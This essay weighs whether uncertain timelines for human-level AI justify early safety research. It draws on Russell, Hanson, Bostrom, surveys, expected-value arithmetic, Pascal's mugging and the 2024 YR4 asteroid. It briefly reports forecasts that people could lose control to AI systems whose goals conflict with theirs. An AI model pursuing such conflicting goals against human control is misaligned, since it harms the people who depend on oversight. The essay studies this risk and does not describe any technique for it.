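Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He compares the problem to a large asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

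The same uncertainty affects someone who is sure that AI is far off. Suppose she knows that superintelligence will arrive in 2100 and that learning to control it will take between 10 and 60 years. The latest safe starting date is then somewhere between 2040 and 2090. If she starts in 2070, she will finish in time only if the work takes 30 years or less.

Russell also thinks Ng chose a misleading comparison. Overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. Russell's own comparison is a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In the fuller version of his story about the aliens' email, which TIME retells, humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply.

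Stuart Russell's concern about AI did not depend on a near date. In *Human Compatible*, he gave a timeline of about eighty years and called it more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. He also wrote in *Scientific American* that there were probably decades to plan for superintelligent machines.

Others have dismissed the subject over much shorter waits than Ng's. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% said in more than 25 years. Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), objected that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. He and Dafoe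 added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change.

The comparison with climate change is only partly apt. Cutting emissions now certainly helps, because today's emissions cause future warming. But the case for early work on AI depends on showing that people can do something useful before they know what the machines will be like.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people can do much useful work on AI risk this far ahead. He gives what is probably the best defence of waiting in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his 2020 Overcoming Bias review of Russell's book. Astronomers would know an asteroid's path and date of impact, but Hanson says the warning about AI is more like hearing that some sort of thing will interact with us in some way at some future time. Someone who heard about nuclear weapons in 1500 could have done almost nothing useful about them.

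Engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures. Advanced AI might turn out to consist of many narrow services, none of which acts on the world as a whole, and preparations for a single powerful machine would then miss the real problems. Russell was also asking a lot, because he wanted the whole field to stop building systems that pursue fixed objectives. Hanson thinks it is usually best in such cases to collect general resources and wait until people know more.

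This is a much better argument than the Mars comparison, but it doesn't lead to Ng's conclusion. Hanson gives a reason not to commit to a detailed solution too early. Saving resources for later is a kind of preparation, and someone still has to keep watch and decide when to stop waiting. Hanson also expects people to know a lot more a decade before advanced AI arrives. They might not, if the last steps come quickly or if, as Yudkowsky predicts, experts can't agree that these are the last steps.

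Dafoe and Russell give an example of how suddenly the outlook can change. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor came nine years later, and in the meantime Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep the idea from Germany. The episode shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but it also fits Hanson's view that useful preparation can begin once the idea is concrete.

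Some early work on AI has proved useful later. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The researchers didn't need to know what ChatGPT would be like, but they had learning systems to experiment on, which nobody had in 1950. By Hanson's standard, then, anyone who expects human-level AI to grow out of today's models no longer has reason to wait. Yann LeCun, who expects it to come from a different kind of system, may still have reason to.

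### Bostrom's argument from 2000

Fifteen years before Ng's remark, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that human-level AI deserved attention even though nobody could say when it would come. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000, published in *Futures* in 2003), he accepts that the history of AI is "littered with broken promises" and that the problem may be too hard for people ever to solve. But neither past failures nor the fact that the idea is frightening shows that nobody will ever build such a machine. Bostrom thinks that assuming human-level AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unjustified as assuming the opposite.

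Anyone who describes the world of 2050 and leaves out human-level AI is making a large assumption that could well be false. A pension forecaster, for example, may assume that people will still do nearly all the work in 2050. The figures then depend on a prediction about AI, even if the forecaster never thought about AI.

So far this shows only that the possibility isn't negligible, and Bostrom wanted to show more. Bostrom, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to five critics, sets out the whole argument:

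1. There is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart people within fifty years.
2. This would have immense consequences.
3. The possibility therefore deserves serious attention.

Two of the critics show that people's opinions about dates don't determine their opinions about importance. According to Bostrom, Ellen Jenkins rejected the first claim but agreed that the subject deserved attention. Steve Fuller accepted the first claim but was unconcerned, because he thought a technology changes history only when large numbers of reasonably well-off people can use it.

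To support the first claim, Bostrom considered what a human-level machine would need in hardware, software, and input and output. He estimated that the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> instructions per second. IBM was planning a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second in about 2005. The upper estimate for the brain was a hundred times higher, or 6.6 doublings, so at two years per doubling the fastest supercomputer would reach it in 2018.

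This projection was almost exactly right. Blue Gene was slower than planned, and no supercomputer reached the equivalent of a billion MIPS until 2008. But in June 2018 the American supercomputer Summit performed 1.22 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations a second. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction, but the difference is small compared with the thousandfold range in Bostrom's estimates for the brain.

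Human-level AI did not follow in 2018. Bostrom had not said that it would, and he was right that the software would be the hardest part to predict. His figures were for running a mind, and today's developers also need enormous computing power to train one. At his upper estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its first twenty years. Developers have since used more than that to train a single model, and such models still learn many things less efficiently than people do.

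Today's leading systems came from neither of the two approaches Bostrom suggested for producing the software. One was to work out how the brain computes and copy its methods. The other was to take apart a frozen human brain with microscopic machines, record the position of every neuron and simulate the whole. Today's systems are neural networks, which are only loosely based on the brain, and they learned mostly from text. But Bostrom did expect that a successful system would have to learn, as a toddler does, rather than follow rules written by programmers, and he allowed for methods that nobody had thought of yet.

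Bostrom called input and output "trivial" because cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. Jenkins found this the most astounding claim in the essay. Bostrom answered that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities from early in life still develop normal minds, with far less input than a computer can have. He was right about work on a screen, since AI has come a long way on text alone. Physical work has proved much harder. Patel reports that as late as November 2026, Ege Erdil's predictions for the following year included AI controlling robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

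These mistakes barely weaken Bostrom's conclusion, because only one route to human-level AI has to work. LEAP's experts, who are cautious by current standards, now think there is roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who ignored the subject in 2000 because of the broken promises would have dismissed a possibility that now looks nearly as likely as not.

### Whether nearer dates make people worry

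Dates may also affect people's concern less than these arguments suggest. A contributor to *My main predictions on how the AI debate will go*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thinks that most people who dismiss the danger don't expect real AGI soon enough to bother about it. On this view, public opinion could change massively once events visibly proved them wrong. Opinion has room to change because the public expects slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2037, seven years later than the experts did.

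*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an analysis of the AIMS survey, found that between the 2021 and 2023 rounds, Americans came to expect advanced AI sooner and to feel more threatened by it. But ChatGPT was released between those rounds and could have caused both changes.

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates by randomly assigning 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group received no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining,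 limits on automation and a universal basic income.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally did not increase worry about jobs or support for any of these policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a date were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that read none, but their policy preferences did not differ.

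UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because readers found that date more believable. This doesn't mean that distant dates worry people more than near ones, because one group can differ significantly from the comparison group while another falls just short, even if the two hardly differ from each other. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller difference.

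A more serious limitation is that the texts did little to change when participants expected job losses, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they had been convinced. It does suggest that announcing an early date is a poor way to win support for a policy. Menon and Zhang point to earlier research in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily increase support for measures against it. That makes sense, since someone could expect to lose her job in 2030 and still think a universal basic income is a bad idea.

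A study at Harvard in March 2026 surveyed 89 people before and after a public event and found that they became more worried (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). However, the event was about the danger of AI, and the surveys did not ask about dates. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

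The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or permanently disempower humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose between seven ranges and each median is the midpoint of a range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

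These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, the second survey came straight after the talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

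The question about extinction had no time limit either, so a person who expected superintelligence in 2100 could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2030. Nobody knows whether the audience left expecting it sooner. To separate the effects of dates and dangers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive an argument about dates, dangers, both or neither, and then ask when they expected AGI. Until someone does this, it is only a plausible guess that most people are unconcerned because they think AGI is remote.

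### Two forecasters who both want a plan

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have very different forecasts but agree that society needs a plan. When they met on Patel's podcast in November 2026, their main disagreement was about whether better software alone, with the same chips and data, could drive an intelligence explosion until ten years of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within about three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

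Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control within a couple of years to AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, unless AI companies slow down substantially.

Patel had planned a debate, but the two men agreed more than he expected. According to his summary, both consider the gap between their probabilities fairly small, and both think antagonising China is a mistake if a good outcome may depend on a global treaty.

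Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what else the plan should include. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagree about whether the mostly friendly behaviour of today's systems is much evidence of how vastly more powerful ones would treat people. Kokotajlo's probability is at least two and a half times Erdil's. That difference could decide whether something as costly as a pause is worthwhile, but it matters much less to the case for working out in advance what to do.

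But neither of them holds the remote view, so their agreement gives someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 below one in 10,000 no reason to want a plan. That person would need a different reason to prepare now, such as Russell's point about how long the work could take, or how much is at stake.

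## Whether a small probability justifies attention

Someone who expects human-level AI to take decades may still want people to study its dangers now, because so much is at stake if she is wrong. Bostrom's 2003 essay relied on an argument of this kind. Applied to the next ten years, it has four premises:

1. The chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years is not negligible.
2. If it arrives, it could do enormous harm, and might even kill everyone.
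3. People can do useful work on this danger beforehand.
4. The work costs little compared with what is at stake.

If all four premises are true, some people should be doing that work now. Someone can accept this conclusion without believing that human-level AI will probably come soon or that companies should stop building it. Critics have disputed every premise and the step from the premises to the conclusion.

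| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI has almost no chance of arriving soon | Premise 1 |
| The future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to predict disaster | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Very capable machines would not be dangerous | Premise 2 |
| Early work will be wasted because nobody knows the design | Premise 3 |
| False alarms cost credibility, money has better uses, and present harms need the attention | Premise 4 |
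| Tiny chances of huge outcomes should not guide decisions | The step to the conclusion |

### A worked example

Suppose human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving within a decade. Suppose also that, if it arrives, it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, which is close to the median estimate AI researchers gave in 2023, and that a research programme would cut that risk by a hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%. The chance that the programme prevents the catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000. Multiplied by the 8 billion people alive, that is 200,000 expected lives saved.

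An expected value is an average over all possible outcomes. The programme has a 1 in 40,000 chance of saving everybody, and otherwise makes no difference to anyone's survival.

The price of saving lives in other ways helps show how much this is worth. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710 it received. At that price, saving 200,000 lives would cost $742 million, so the research programme is the better buy if it costs less. The table changes one number at a time.

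| Change to the example | Expected lives | Most the programme could cost and still match malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | $742 million |
| Chance of arrival is 20% | 800,000 | $3 billion |
| Chance of arrival is 1% | 40,000 | $148 million |
| Chance of arrival is 1 in 10,000 | 400 | $1.5 million |
| Chance of catastrophe after arrival is 1% | 40,000 | $148 million |
| Work cuts the risk by a ten-thousandth of itself | 2,000 | $7.4 million |
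| Work achieves nothing | 0 | $0 |

The programme could also do more harm than good. Safety research sometimes makes AI more useful, as training on human judgements did for ChatGPT, so it could lead to dangerous systems sooner. If the programme raised the risk by 1% of its current level, the expected loss would be 200,000 lives.

The least certain number in the example is the effect of the work, although people argue mostly about the date. Forecasters can use trends and surveys to estimate the chance of early arrival, but nobody has measured how much research reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and "one hundredth" is only an illustration. Because the numbers are multiplied together, overestimating the effect of the work by a factor of a hundred distorts the result as much as overestimating the chance of early arrival by the same factor.

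### Fermi's ten percent

In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb a neutron. If the splitting released more neutrons, uranium might sustain the chain reaction he had thought of in 1933, and someone could build a bomb. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!"

When Rabi and Szilard asked Fermi why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and added that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

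Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, explains that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but meant different things by it. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions.

Szilard's first precaution was cheap. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would succeed, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon.

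People worried about AI often retell this story, but some are careful about what they conclude from it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, declines to draw a general lesson about every remote possibility. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* questions whether the story is really about multiplying a low probability by a high impact. Ten percent isn't low, and most people would act on a 10% chance of death without calculating anything. The story is famous because the chain reaction worked. Rabi's reply would have been just as sensible if uranium had released no neutrons, but few people would have repeated it.

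### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) reports that the chance was 1.2% on 27 January 2025, reached 3.1% on 18 February, and had fallen to 0.004% by 23 February.

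Space agencies had agreed in advance how to respond to such odds. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), from the group of agencies that plans asteroid missions, sets out three steps:

| Step | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start planning possible space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
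| Start planning emergency measures on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

The document calls the 1% threshold a compromise between alarming people too readily and warning them too late.

The first two steps took a great deal of experts' time. As the asteroid faded, only the largest telescopes could follow it. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers shared their schedules to avoid wasting telescope time. Engineers checked whether any of several spacecraft already in flight could visit the asteroid, but none was suitable. They also discussed pushing it off course or destroying it with a nuclear explosion. Kathryn Kumamoto, who leads planetary defence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said the asteroid "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing".

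Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* explains why waiting for better information was not an option. If the asteroid had disappeared from view before astronomers ruled out an impact, they might not have had a definite answer until 2028, four years before the possible collision. Simulations suggested that one spacecraft could deflect a 90-metre asteroid by hitting it, but the small change in its path would take ten years to add up to a miss. Astronomers did rule out an impact with Earth, so no mission was needed. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that it won't hit the Moon either.

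In the worked example, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, which is below the 1% at which agencies start planning missions. But the asteroid threatened one city at most. Even if an impact had been certain to kill ten million people, a 3.1% chance of it would have meant 310,000 expected deaths, compared with 20 million for a 0.25% chance of losing 8 billion people.

But the comparison has serious limits. Three centres independently calculated the asteroid's odds of hitting the Earth from measurements of its position. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that the chance of an impact often rises at first and then drops quickly to zero, because new measurements narrow down the possible orbits until none meets the Earth. Forecasts about AI rest on judgement. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more,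 and years of extra evidence have not made them converge. Fermi's 10% was also a judgement, but an afternoon's experiment could test the physics behind it, and no such experiment exists for human-level AI.

Planetary defence is also easier to agree on. Nobody benefits from an asteroid impact, and NASA had already changed an asteroid's path in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. Delaying AI would deprive people of its benefits, and nobody has a tested method for controlling superintelligence. The two precedents support investigating a deadly possibility when its odds are 3% or 10%, but they can't establish whether the odds for AI are that high.

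### Pascal's mugging

If the stakes are high enough, the same arithmetic seems to justify almost anything. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises that the next day he will use magic to repay him many times over. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger will keep his word, and the mugger offers two trillion times what is in the wallet. The expected value of handing it over is then twice the value of keeping it. If Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand it over, and if he becomes more doubtful, the mugger only has to promise more.

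Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that any nonzero chance of a good, however tiny, is better than the certainty of any modest good, provided the first good is large enough. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or fund speculative research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research even if that chance is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

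Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to reject. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Reducing the chance by another 1% of its current value and multiplying the number of lives by ten again also seems like an improvement. Each further step of this kind seems to make things better, but after 1,375 steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million.

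Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that there are only three responses, all unattractive. One is to accept the final gamble. Another is to refuse some step along the way, and so hold that no gain, however large, could make up for a slight fall in probability. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

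Wilkinson accepts the gamble because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Some economists avoid fanaticism by capping how much an outcome can count, so that each extra life adds less than the one before. But then the value of saving someone today may depend on how many good lives there have already been, and a donor might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson defends this argument against later criticism in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Christian Tarsney takes a position between the two sides, which a forum *Summary* of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* calls permissivism. On this view, a reasonable person's preferences need not settle such choices either way.

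Wilkinson also doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In studies he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These probabilities are far larger than those in the philosophers' puzzles. People could similarly treat a 1% chance of early human-level AI as no chance at all.

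### Whether the sceptics' figures are tiny

The dispute about fanaticism matters here only if the probabilities are tiny. Sceptics' own estimates of the probability of early arrival vary greatly. The table combines some of them with the rest of the worked example.

| Chance of early arrival | Where the figure comes from | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the programme prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
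| 20% | Top of Ege Erdil's range for a runaway advance within three years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | Superforecasters in 2022, for AGI by 2030 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | The forum essay on frozen skills, for AGI by the end of 2032 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | A participant in another forum discussion, for AGI by the end of 2035 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million |

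The dates and definitions differ, and the last two writers put the chance below the figure shown. They might also dispute the 5% chance of catastrophe.

Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, but they disagree about where to put it. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men don't worry about that risk. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Every probability in the table is above Monton's threshold. Under Buffon's threshold, the superforecasters should still take the risk of catastrophe seriously but could ignore the chance that any particular programme would prevent it.

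Applying a probability threshold to each contribution separately leads to bad decisions. A driver could justify never wearing a seat belt because the chance of a fatal crash on any one journey is minute, although the risk over a lifetime is not. If a thousand researchers shared the work on AI, each could say that her own share was too unlikely to matter, and nobody would do the work. It makes more sense to ask whether the overall risk is large enough to notice, and then whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

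Judged this way, an estimate of 20% or 1% is far from Pascal's mugging. Engineers and insurers routinely deal with risks as unlikely as a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing everyone alive. Price (2024) makes a similar reply in *Big bang, low bar*, noting that the probabilities of AI disaster that people actually claim are "very far from tiny". The title is meant as a risk-management slogan, meaning that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

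The objection starts to hold somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the programme saves 400 expected lives, which justifies spending about $1.5 million, enough for a small research team for a year or two. If someone also thinks that human-level AI would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the programme saves eight expected lives, which justifies about $30,000. An advocate who wants a large programme at those odds has to add trillions of future people to the stakes, and the argument then works like the mugger's. Probabilities this low are also hard to estimate, because nobody can tell a good estimate from one that is ten times too high.

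The chance of catastrophe in the last row, 1 in 200,000, would still interest people who watch for asteroids. Their usual threshold of concern is 1 in a million, according to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025). But they calculate their odds from orbits, and tracking one more object takes very little extra work.

A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI arriving early at 1 in 10,000 should also allow for mistakes in her own reasoning. Suppose there is a 1% chance that her argument is wrong, and that AGI would then have a 10% chance of arriving early. That possibility alone contributes 1 in 1,000, ten times her stated figure. Price gives NASA as an example of such overconfidence. Its managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135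 missions ended in disaster.

A Pascal's mugger can also use this point, since anyone might be wrong about magic. The possibility of error shouldn't change a sceptic's view much unless she has a particular reason to distrust her argument. The essay on frozen skills provides such a reason, because AI's results in mathematics have since undermined part of its argument.

### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

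Other sceptics give no number. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also warns that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which society keeps functioning, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.

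The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He says people made the same mistake about timelines when they assumed human-level AI was remote because they didn't know when it would arrive. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Few people would find it reassuring that nobody knew what it was going to do.

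Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen's conclusion:

- **Inventions have never killed everyone.** That is true of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture. But when more intelligent human species appeared, Alexander says, they wiped out their predecessors each time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so someone has to argue for one of them.
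- **Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.** A person could list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1% chance. But the list could be longer or shorter, and nothing makes the items equally likely.
- **Nobody has proved that AI will kill us.** Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence did not show that it was safe.

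These replies answer anyone who is reassured by uncertainty, but they don't establish that the risk is high. Alexander says someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That can't be right for every statement, because "AI will kill everyone in 2031" and the same claim about 2032 and 2033 can't each have a 50% chance. Alexander's estimate of 33% comes from thinking about the subject at length and needs its own defence.

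He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who does not claim that everything will be fine. In his essay, Cowen argues against slowing AI down because the world is about to become less stable anyway, AI offers immense benefits, and a delay might let China lead. But he accepts the case for studying AI's dangers, and he supports work on making it safe and has funded some of it.

### What early work might cost

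Much early work on AI will probably turn out to be about the wrong kind of system. The worked example already allows for this, because in it the programme removes only a hundredth of the risk. Wrong guesses can also produce useful tools. In 1934 Szilard wrongly suspected that beryllium could sustain a chain reaction. While testing the idea, he and a colleague found that beryllium gives off slow neutrons when it is next to radium. By December 1938 he had given up on chain reactions, and that month he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Only weeks later he heard that uranium could split, and in 1939 he used the same neutron source to show that uranium releases fast neutrons.

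**False alarms.** If experts issue ten unrelated warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 60% chance that none will, so the experts could be accurate and still look foolish. Asteroid scientists reduce this problem by publishing the odds, explaining in advance that the odds will probably fall, and formally ending each alert. AI forecasters can also publish their odds, but they can't promise that the question will be settled in a few weeks. Dramatic warnings may not achieve much anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public engagement, and that concern grows more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. These are mostly objections to public campaigns, since researchers can study a danger without publicity.

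One objection is that the money would do more good elsewhere. Malaria nets, for example, prevent deaths now, and trials have measured their effect. On the figures in the worked example, a $100 million research programme is far more cost-effective than nets, but its benefit is a guess. A cautious donor might reasonably require the research to look ten times as cost-effective as nets. By that standard the programme could cost at most $74 million if human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving within the decade, and $15 million if the chance is 1%. The objection therefore limits how much to spend, but it rules out spending altogether only for people who think the work is useless or the danger is tiny.

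**Attention to present harms.** Some critics fear that talk of extinction makes people forget about biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

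In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in the third by 0.25. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was slight, ran in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

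This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about discrimination or misinformation, at least straight afterwards. But the critics also worry about politicians, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money to divide between subjects. A survey of people who have just read five headlines can't show whether a parliament that debates superintelligence spends less time on facial recognition.

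### Grounds for study and grounds for restriction

A probability that is high enough to justify research may be far too low to justify stopping AI development. Suppose, as before, that a $100 million research programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by one hundredth of its current level. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, that money could instead save about 27,000 lives. Suppose also that a pause in AI development would cut the risk by a tenth, but would delay new medicines and make people poorer, doing as much harm as the loss of four million lives. On these invented figures, the risk would have to be about 15 times as high to justify the pause as to justify the research.

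| Chance that human-level AI kills everyone if it arrives | Research is worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above | A pause is worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 50% |

Going by the first row, someone who shares the superforecasters' 1% estimate should fund the research and oppose the pause, while someone with Daniel Kokotajlo's much higher estimate should support both. Someone with Erdil's 10–20% estimate should also support a pause going by the first row, but not going by the second. Erdil can therefore consistently want a plan and still think it is too early to pause.

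Restrictions can also backfire in ways that research usually doesn't. If one country paused and a less careful one took the lead, the risk could rise, which is part of Cowen's objection. Szilard faced a similar problem in 1939. He needed only one willing lender to test whether uranium released neutrons, but he couldn't keep the answer secret unless every physicist who might find it cooperated. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back their results. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same discovery, and the head of Columbia's physics department decided there was no point in waiting.

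Price blurs this distinction when he suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. The comparison is a sensible reason to take the danger seriously, but if it were a rule about what companies may build, even someone who put the total risk at 1 in 200,000 would have to forbid human-level AI, whatever the benefits. Patients accept far greater risks from surgery because they expect to gain from it, although they choose those risks for themselves, and most people would have no say in whether a company built human-level AI.

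Governments can also prepare restrictions without imposing them, much as SMPAG plans missions at a 1% chance of impact without launching them. For example, they could work out how to verify a pause and which test results would justify one. This would cost about as much as other research and would save time if the danger became clearer. But governments would probably have to argue about whether AI had crossed their threshold, whereas asteroid scientists can calculate when an object has crossed theirs.
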